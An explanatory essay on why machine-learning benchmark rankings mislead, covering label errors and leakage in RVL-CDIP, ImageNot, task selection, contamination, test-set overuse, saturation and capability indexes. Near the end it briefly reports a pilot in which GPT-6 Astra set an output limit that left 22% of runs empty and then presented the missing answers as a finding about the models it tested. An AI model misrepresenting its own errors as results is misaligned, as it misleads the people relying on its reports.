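| Codes that give away the answer | An identification code on 92% of pages, from which a classifier can guess the page type 69% of the time |
| Text-recognition software | Each team chooses its own, and the choice changes accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points |

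Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking the labels. The makers of RVL-CDIP had never defined its 16 types, so the auditors wrote their own definitions. Another team might define some types differently. By the auditors' definitions, 5.2% of the pages fit none of the types, 3.8% belong to a different type from the one recorded, and 1.5% fit more than one. The label error rate is 31% for pages labeled as letters, many of which are memos, but only 1.5% for resumes.

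LayoutLLM disagrees with the recorded label on only 480 test pages, but the reviewers moved 1,166 test pages to a different type. On at least 686 of those, LayoutLLM must have given the same wrong answer as the original labellers, so its 98.8% score does not mean that the task is nearly solved.

Forms with the same layout but different entries count as duplicates, because a system can recognise the type mostly from the layout. More than 80% of the test pages showing product specifications have a duplicate in the training data, compared with 4% of the handwritten pages. The overall duplicate rate is almost the same in the validation set as in the test set. The duplicates were evidently in the collection before anyone divided it, so a new random split would not remove them.

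The companies had stamped the codes on the pages to keep track of them during the lawsuits. Pages with neighbouring codes tend to be of the same type, perhaps because they came from the same files. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of a model called Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

Removing duplicates could also lower scores if the remaining pages were harder. To check this, Larson and Leach used zero-shot models, which classify pages without training on RVL-CDIP and so cannot have learned from its duplicates. The zero-shot image models did about as well on the pages without duplicates as on the full test set, while the trained models lost 1.8 to 4.2 points. The remaining pages were therefore not much harder in themselves.

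Text-recognition software matters because RVL-CDIP supplies only images, and many models need the text. These are the results for two models with two programs:

| Model | Accuracy with Tesseract | Accuracy with Textract |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLM | 89.4% | 93.5% |

LayoutLM scores higher than BERT with either OCR program, Textract or Tesseract. But if one paper tested BERT with Textract and another tested LayoutLM with Tesseract, BERT would seem better by about 3 points. The published scores of successive LayoutLM versions differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points. Four of the 23 papers that used OCR software do not clearly say which program they used.

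### The scores after the repairs

Larson and Leach then retrained 13 models on corrected labels and pages without codes. They scored them on a repaired test set that also leaves out duplicates and pages with no single right answer. They tested the models on 1,002 new documents as well, most of them created after 2006 and unrelated to tobacco. These are the six models that did best on the original test set:

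| Model | Original test set | Repaired test set | New documents, original training | New documents, repaired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 96.1% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 96.6% |
| Linear classifier using text and image features | 93.1% | 96.0% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| DiT (image only) | 92.8% | 94.3% | 71.2% | 84.2% |
| RoBERTa (text only) | 92.5% | 94.1% | 88.8% | 93.4% |
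| BERT (text only) | 92.3% | 93.4% | 86.6% | 91.6% |

All 13 models scored higher after the repairs, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The separate effects of the repairs do not add up to the total change. For LayoutLMv3, correcting the labels raised the score by 2.7 points, removing the codes lowered it by 0.3 and leaving out duplicates lowered it by 1.8. These sum to a gain of about 0.6, but the actual gain was 1.7. One reason is that test pages without duplicates have more wrong labels than the others, so part of the 1.8-point loss disappeared once the labels were right.

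The repairs hardly changed the order of these six models. Only the linear classifier, a much simpler method, moved up, overtaking LayoutLM. On the new documents, however, LayoutLMv3 fell from first place to sixth of the 13 models when trained on the original data. Most of its loss came from handwritten pages. It classified at most 31% of them correctly after training on the original labels, compared with 93% after training on the corrected ones.

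The zero-shot models, by contrast, scored higher on the new documents than on the original test set. SigLIP 2 scored 54.0% on the original set and 93.1% on the new one, higher than any image-only model trained on RVL-CDIP. The new set contains only clear examples of 12 of the 16 types, which may make it easier. Even so, the published ranking was a poor guide to which model would classify modern documents best.

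Several of these problems leave signs that a reader can look for in other benchmarks:

- The best score is higher than the share of labels that are right.
- The leading systems differ by less than a change in preprocessing would make.
- Someone originally collected the data for another purpose, which may have left stamps, copies or unreliable categories.
- The makers published no definitions of the classes.
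- Models that trained on the dataset do much worse on similar new data, while models that did not train on it do better there.

Larson and Leach advise researchers to use the repaired version of RVL-CDIP and to report results on new documents too. They would keep the benchmark because no other one for this task is comparable in size and popularity. Old results are harder to correct because, for 26 of the 34 papers they surveyed, nobody can rescore the model without retraining it. If the model's answer for each test page had been published, anyone could check those answers against the corrected labels.

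### ImageNot

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that rankings carry over to other data far better than scores do. He calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. For example, ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on a rebuilt test set, although their accuracy fell by more than 10 points. But the rebuilt set had the same classes and came from the same photo site, and the models had all trained on ImageNet.

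In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on a dataset they designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible, except in size. They started with LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion pictures and captions from the web, and chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes. For each noun, a language model selected 1,000 pictures whose captions were close in meaning to the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels by hand.

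| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Image searches | LAION-5B |
| Classes | 1,000, many closely related (147 are dogs) | 1,000 others, mostly unrelated |
| Labels | People checked each picture | Software matched captions to definitions |
| Accuracy of AlexNet | 57% | about 40% |
| Accuracy of the best model | 85% | about 60% |

They then trained nine well-known network designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). Because they already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, they might have kept adjusting a model until it reached the expected rank. To prevent this, they gave every model the same number of tuning runs and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train at all.

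The nine models finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Nine models can finish in 362,880 orders, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. The relative gains matched too, with the best model's accuracy about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets (85/57 and 60/40). Across all nine models, accuracy relative to AlexNet's had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets, and a straight line fitted to these ratios had a slope of 1.01.

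ImageNot's many wrong labels did not change the order of the systems, which fits the earlier formula for unrelated errors. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes theoretical work showing that if labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank systems is to collect one label for each of many examples instead of several labels for fewer examples. This approach does not help when systems learn the labellers' mistakes, as they did on RVL-CDIP.

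### How far the stability extends

Salaudeen and Hardt chose models that had each marked a clear advance, and such models are easier to rank consistently than models with similar scores. When they trained the designs three times on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. Models with similar scores also changed order on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets. On the version with pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, Recht and colleagues found that nine of the top 13 models by top-5 accuracy moved, each by only one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which reviews this evidence, finds that the order of ImageNet models is largely the same under several metrics, but that finer comparisons depend on the metric.

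Rankings were less stable in other experiments. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) describes a test of 500 randomly generated network designs, each trained from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset called Insects but tended to do badly on one called Powerline. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite an earlier study in which rankings were less consistent on small, older datasets, although the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was still strong. They suggest that size and diversity make a dataset good for ranking models.

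The training data may also matter. All nine models in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same pictures, so only their designs differed. Models that combine pictures and text usually learn from different collections, and their order varies more from one dataset to another. *LOVM* (2023) compares ways of predicting which of these models will do best on a new dataset. Ranking them by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order every time, so it misses these changes in order, which were larger for datasets unlike ordinary photographs.

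### When the choice of tasks decides the winner

The ranking is also less stable when a benchmark combines several tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated the averages for smaller sets of tasks. Six different models ranked first across the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Another model might have led the table if SuperGLUE's makers had picked other tasks from the proposals they received.

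The model with the best overall score on Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs, did not come first on any of the five tasks listed separately. Dehghani and colleagues also show four rankings that each leave out one task, and three different models come first across them.

They found the same problem in VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks on which they compared 32 models. Its tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tasks about the layout of a scene. Each group had a different winner. To measure how well two rankings agree over all their positions, they used Kendall's tau:

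tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. Rankings on single VTAB tasks had an average tau of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, so on average about one pair of models in five was in the opposite order.

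These results do not contradict ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt compared models that clearly differed in quality on two versions of one kind of task, whereas Dehghani and colleagues compared many models of similar quality on different kinds of tasks. Hardt writes that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet years does not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models, where the overall ranking becomes more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied. Even if a reader cares about only one task, a ranking is more reliable if it holds on a second dataset for that kind of task.

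*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* objects more broadly to treating ImageNet or GLUE as a measure of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which a museum claims to hold everything in the world, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. A benchmark is likewise a finite collection that particular people chose. Its tasks often reflect what data was available rather than a theory of what vision or language understanding consists of. The paper does not deny that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes, such as comparing speech recognition methods.

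On this view, no amount of agreement between rankings can justify the larger claim by itself. For example, two language benchmarks may rank models identically because both test whether one sentence follows from another. Neither ranking would show which model writes better summaries.

### Contamination and practice

Outsiders usually do not know what text a language model was trained on, so they cannot tell whether its lead on a shared test set comes from that text or from a better design. The ImageNet challenge largely avoided this problem by giving teams the same training pictures.

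One source of advantage is contamination, the presence of test examples or close copies in the training data. Suppose that Model A answers 80% of new questions correctly and Model B answers 77%. If a fifth of the test questions were in Model B's training data and it gets all of those right, its score is

0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 100% = 81.6%.

Model B now ranks first, although Model A is better on new questions. Contamination that affected both models equally would distort the ranking less, but readers can seldom check whether the effect was equal.

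A model can also score higher after training on the same kind of task, even if it has seen none of the test questions. For example, a developer might train it on thousands of multiple-choice questions because popular benchmarks use that format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They do not consider it misconduct, because it is a legitimate way to improve a model. But it makes comparisons misleading if one model has had much more of this training than another.

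Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried Hardt's suggestion of preparing models equally just before the test. They fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on the same examples of the task. Before fine-tuning, newer models did better on MMLU, the set of college-level questions, than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. After fine-tuning, the two groups followed the same trend. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so the ability to answer such questions no longer seemed to appear suddenly in large models.

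Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Without the extra training, even benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often ranked the models differently. According to Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, the average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 once every model had trained for each test. Assuming no ties, this means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88% on average. Much of the earlier disagreement seems to have come from unequal preparation.

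Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend the ordinary test for judging how a model performs as delivered, and theirs for judging what it can achieve after adaptation. The ordinary ranking is therefore more useful to a company that plans to use a model unchanged, and theirs to one that plans to fine-tune it on its own data. Their method works only for models that researchers can fine-tune, which excludes any whose developer does not allow it.

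### The March 2026 follow-up

A model's test score can depend on which practice examples it is trained on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on the maths test MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Some tests have no suitable practice examples. Those supplied with MMLU, for example, are mostly reading-comprehension questions.

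Wang and Heckel therefore developed a method that needs only one example with its answer. It has two stages, both using reinforcement learning:

1. The model practises on the one example, which teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each test question several times without seeing the recorded answer. It receives a reward for each response that agrees with its own most common answer to that question.

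Changing the example used in the first stage moved the score on MATH500 by less than 1 point. Practising on the test questions might inflate scores even without the answers, so Wang and Heckel let the models practise on one half of MATH500 and tested them on the other. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, with versions that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average than the original model. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models, the gap nearly vanished, and the original model beat several of the others. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the answers of a much stronger model, kept its lead.

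Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning largely reflected greater familiarity with the task. The 27-point figure probably overstates the gap to be explained, because it combines scores from different papers, which may have run the tests differently. Another possible reading of the result is that their method, itself a form of reinforcement learning, gave the original model some of the same improvement that the other teams had achieved. Either way, the published gaps were a poor guide to how the models would compare after equal preparation.

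Developers also have a motive to prepare their models for well-known tests. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats a public ranking as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the organisers gave every model the same training before the test, under mild conditions there would be exactly one equilibrium, which would rank the models by their underlying quality. The proof concerns an idealised game, so it does not show how much real developers would change their behaviour.

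### Overuse of a test set

A ranking can mislead even if no test example is in the training data. Each time researchers keep the version that scored better, they learn a little about the test set. After many rounds, they may have selected systems that suit those particular examples.

As an extreme case, suppose a team sends a server 100 sets of random yes-or-no answers to 2,000 test examples. Each set scores close to 50%. The team reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 sets by taking the majority answer for each example. The combined answers would score about 57%, and with 500 sets they would score about 66%. But the team has no working system, and its accuracy on new examples would still be 50%.

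Dehghani and colleagues explain that, in general, this kind of attack can inflate accuracy by an amount that grows with √(*i*/*N*), where *i* is the number of scores the team has seen and *N* is the number of test examples. In theory, once *i* is much larger than *N*, the score may be unrelated to the system's quality. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and according to Hardt, more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it, each probably after many unpublished trials.

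In practice, researchers have found little damage of this kind. Newer models kept their lead over older ones on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Dehghani and colleagues also cite a study of many classification contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete on shared data. The study found no significant overfitting from repeated use of the test data. One possible reason is that ordinary researchers try ideas they expect to work in general, while the attack above uses the scores only to fit the test set. Another is the number of classes, since theoretical work shows that a test with many classes is much harder to overfit in this way.

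This evidence comes mostly from tests for which researchers could obtain new examples. For rare or one-time events, they may be unable to build a second test set to check. Dehghani and colleagues also mention cases where a team gained an advantage by deliberately using the test set more often than its rivals. A limit on submissions is therefore still useful, and readers can give more weight to a result if the team chose its final system before seeing the test score.

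### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them reliably. The maximum may be well below 100% if some labels are wrong. On a test with 500 tasks, scores of 93% and 94% differ by five tasks, so a few faulty tasks could decide the order. The margin on that difference is about ±2.2 points by the approximation used earlier.

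SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, lost its value for comparing leading models partly because of such faults. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it no longer relied on it because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, but they do not simply cancel out. A test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. A capable model that used another name would fail, while a model that had memorized the original solution would pass. The extra points near the top of the ranking may then come from memorization, much as the highest scores on RVL-CDIP came partly from reproducing wrong labels. A low score on such a test set can still be informative, since a model that fails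 most of the sound tasks is probably weak at this kind of work.

The usual response is a harder benchmark, as when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Some researchers have instead proposed dynamic benchmarks, where people keep adding examples that current models get wrong. But Hardt's group has proved that progress on these can stall after a few rounds.

Harder tests also need people who can tell which answers are right, and this becomes difficult as models surpass their human graders. Developers can have one model grade another and use a small number of human labels to correct the grading model's bias. According to Hardt, when the model under test is at least as good as the grading model, even the best such correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

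## Comparing methods when no shared test set exists

Many tasks have no shared test set, and even where one exists, the two papers that a reader wants to compare may not have used it. Restating both scores at a common prevalence and adding margins of error helps, but it does not show which paper had the harder examples. These are the remaining options, from strongest to weakest:

| Option | Cost | Typical failure |
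|---|---|---|
| Run both systems on one test set | Access to both systems, plus labelled examples | The examples suit one system, or one system is badly set up |
| Run each system on the other's test set too | Access to both systems and both test sets | Each system wins on its own set |
| Compare each system's margin over a baseline that both papers tested | Reading time | The same margin means different things on easy and hard tests |
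| Link the two tests statistically | Scores for systems that took both tests | Too few shared systems, or tests of different abilities |
| Report that the scores cannot be ordered | None | Readers rank the scores anyway |

### Running the systems again

The best test set for comparing two systems is one that neither team used while building its system. A bank could label a sample of its recent messages, which would also have the prevalence that matters to it. If the systems share many of their mistakes, about 800 messages may be enough to detect a gap of 2.5 points. The usual obstacle is access to the systems. If a team has not released its system, the bank has to rebuild it from the paper, and a low score may only reflect a poor copy.

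If the only labelled data are the papers' own test sets, the teams can run both systems on both sets and publish all four scores. They do not need to exchange any private messages, because each team can send the other its software instead. Here is an invented result:

| | Team 1's test set | Team 2's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1's detector | 92% | 81% |
| Team 2's detector | 88% | 86% |

The original papers would have reported 92% and 86%, which makes Team 1's detector look 6 points better. But each detector wins on its own team's set. Let *d* be the true lead of Team 1's detector and *h* the advantage of being tested at home, and suppose that *h* is the same for both. Then

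*d* + *h* = 4 and *d* − *h* = −5,

so *h* is 4.5 points and *d* is −0.5. The detectors are about equally good, and the published gap arose because Team 1's test set is 6.5 points easier. If one detector had won on both sets, a reader could have ranked them without assuming anything about *h*.

A method often scores better on its own study's dataset because it was trained on that dataset. StarCoder2, for example, did much better on PrimeVul after training on PrimeVul than after training on BigVul. To compare methods rather than finished systems, researchers therefore need a larger experiment in which they train each method on each dataset before testing it.

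### Margins over a common baseline

When nobody can run the systems again, an older system that was tested in both papers can serve as a reference point. Suppose System A scores 80% on Test X and System B scores 60% on Test Y. System C, the older one, scores 70% on X and 40% on Y. Test Y is evidently harder for C, so B's 60% may be the better result.

How much better depends on how the reader measures the margin:

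| Measure of the margin | A over C, on X | B over C, on Y | B's predicted score on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 20 | 90% |
| Share of C's errors removed | 33% | 33% | 80% |
| Log-odds | 0.54 | 0.81 | 84% |

B's margin is twice A's in percentage points, but A and B removed the same share of errors. Percentage points are the least suitable measure here because a system that starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points.

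Sun, Yu and colleagues explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) that margins also depend on a test's mix of easy and hard questions. If a new system beats the baseline by 2 points on easy questions and by 20 on hard ones, its margin is 5.6 points on a test with 80% easy questions and 16.4 on a test with 20%. If a system is better than the baseline on easy questions but worse on hard ones, the mix can determine which of the two scores higher overall.

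Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this distortion. They measure difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate *W*, the average distance a test's questions would have to move along the scale to match the mix of difficulties a reader cares about. If the gap between two systems changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty, the measured gap is wrong by at most *L* × *W*. If *L* is 20 points and *W* is 0.1, the error is at most 2 points. Of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined, 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even mix.

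The baseline must also be the same system, run in the same way. CROMA's two published scores on one benchmark differ by 32 points, so a new model's margin over CROMA would depend mostly on which score it was compared with.

### Linking two tests through one system

Statistical linking builds on the log-odds row of the table. The log-odds of a score *p* is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 0 at 50% and changes faster near the ends of the scale. For example, going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%.

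| | Score | Log-odds | Lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A on Test X | 80% | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| System C on Test X | 70% | 0.85 | |
| System B on Test Y | 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| System C on Test Y | 40% | −0.41 | |

To predict B's score on X, add its lead to C's log-odds there. The sum is 0.85 + 0.81 = 1.66, which converts back to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.66)) = 84%.

B is therefore predicted to beat A on X by 4 points. The same steps give A a predicted score of 53% on Y, 7 points below B.

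The prediction rests on three assumptions:

- One underlying ability determines the scores on both tests. If X tested arithmetic and Y tested grammar, B's lead over C on Y would be no guide to its arithmetic.
- The difficulty gap between the tests is the same for every system. C's log-odds are 1.25 lower on Y than on X, and A's and B's would have to fall by the same amount.
- The test protocol was the same throughout. For instance, C must not have had tools in one paper and none in the other.

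Even if all three hold, chance error in C's scores can reverse the result. With 200 examples in each test, C's margin of error is about 6 points on X and 7 on Y. Suppose chance gave C only eight extra correct answers on X and eight too few on Y, so its true scores are 66% and 44%. A's lead over C then becomes 0.72 and B's becomes 0.65, so A is ahead instead of B.

The standard error of a log-odds is about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of examples. Combining the errors of all four scores gives B a lead over A of 0.27 ± 0.61 with 200 examples per test and 0.27 ± 0.27 with 1,000, so even 1,000 examples would leave the order in doubt. These margins treat the four scores as independent, but A and C answered the same questions on X, and B and C did on Y, so a reader with the result for each question could usually narrow the margins. More shared systems would also help, because the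 link would no longer depend on chance variation in C's scores alone.

### Item response theory

The link through System C is a small case of item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who took different exams. Flach (2019), in *Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning*, argued that researchers should treat a classifier's ability and a dataset's difficulty in the same way, as hidden quantities to be estimated from many test results. In the simplest version, the probability that a system answers a question correctly is

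1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the system's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of θ and *b* that best fit all the known results. If different systems attempted two questions and half of each group failed, the question that the stronger group attempted receives the higher difficulty.

Epoch AI applies this idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

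expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, can have very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
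| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The example with A, B and C assumed equal slopes. If Test X had WeirdML's slope and Test Y had ARC-AGI's, A's lead over C would be 0.54/0.08, or 6.7 capability points, and B's would be 0.81/0.21, or 3.9. A would then be the better system, even though all four scores are unchanged. Scores from one shared system are not enough to estimate the slopes, so comparing A and B through C alone cannot rule out this error.

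The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to them, with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish models of different capability.

Those intervals can be wider than the gaps between neighbouring models. In Epoch AI's published figures for leading models, o3 had an index value of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3).

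An index of this kind also needs enough models that have been tested on more than one of its benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes on the organisation, Anthropic's values are not comparable with Epoch AI's because too few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

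### How well one number describes a model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted it to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose a single number per model for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Many of the scores came from outside sources that ran their tests in different ways.

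The resulting values carry information beyond the benchmarks themselves. Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same comparison.

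The model's predictions of individual scores were less consistent. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the developers had optimised for different things. They also suspect the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well.

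Two models with the same index value can therefore differ considerably on a particular test. In an earlier set of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had a value of 139.2 at certain settings, but scored 74% and 58% on a set of competition maths problems. The order of two models can also depend on which tests the index includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version limited to software engineering.

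Epoch AI also compared the index with performance on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because the work on every one of those tasks would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

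Hong (2026) tested their successors in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest index values, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The October results may explain why, since models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so a high value on an index built from them is weak evidence of good judgement.

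### Which benchmarks to include

Anyone who builds an index has to choose its benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) tested whether a small, carefully chosen set of benchmarks is better than all the available ones. It used developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark.

Lin and Lin hid some of the benchmarks, fitted a curve to each of the others to put them on one scale, and checked how well the resulting ranking of models matched the ranking on the hidden benchmarks. Using the full collection instead of a chosen set of ten raised the average rank correlation slightly, from 0.804 to 0.839, and from 0.765 to 0.802 in a second comparison that covered more benchmarks. With the full collection, fitting curves did only modestly better than standardising each benchmark's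 scores and averaging them, which gave 0.827 in the first comparison and 0.765 in the second.

The drawback of including everything is that similar benchmarks count several times. When Lin and Lin added complete copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking, although the copies added no new information. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. The weighting barely changed the predictions for hidden benchmarks, and it could backfire when models had scores on different members of a group of similar benchmarks. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model.

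More benchmarks do not help if they all lack questions at the same level of difficulty. In an October paper, Sun and colleagues show that if a test has no questions in some range of difficulty, a model can improve substantially in that range without any change in its score. Repeating the test does not reveal the improvement. They rewrote existing questions to fill the largest gaps, and adding three of these to each benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

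### When the scores cannot be ordered

If two papers have no system in common and nobody can rerun either system, their scores usually cannot be ranked. The same is true if the only link is a baseline whose margin of error is larger than the difference it is used to estimate. Reporting what is missing is still useful because it shows the next researcher which experiment to run. For example, a report could say, "A scored 80% on X and B scored 60% on Y; no system has been tested on both."

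### What a paper should report

Authors can make later comparisons much easier by reporting the following:

- **The test set:** its name, version, subset and split, with the number of examples in each class and where they came from.
- **The labels:** the definition of each class, who assigned the labels, and the error rate in a rechecked sample.
- **The four counts:** true and false positives and negatives at a stated threshold, given separately for every round of cross-validation.
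- **The answer to each example:** with these, others can run paired tests and rescore the system if someone corrects the labels.
- **The training data:** its source and size, and any overlap with the test set.
- **The test protocol:** preprocessing, prompts, settings, number of attempts and the version of the scoring code. For agents, Zhu and colleagues also ask authors to state which parts they held fixed and which earlier results are comparable. If an agent searches the live web, the date matters too, because the pages it finds will change.
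- **At least two well-known older systems:** the authors should run these themselves under the same protocol and choose systems of clearly different ability, so that others can estimate both the difficulty and the slope of the test.
- **The system itself:** or, failing that, enough detail for another team to rebuild it.
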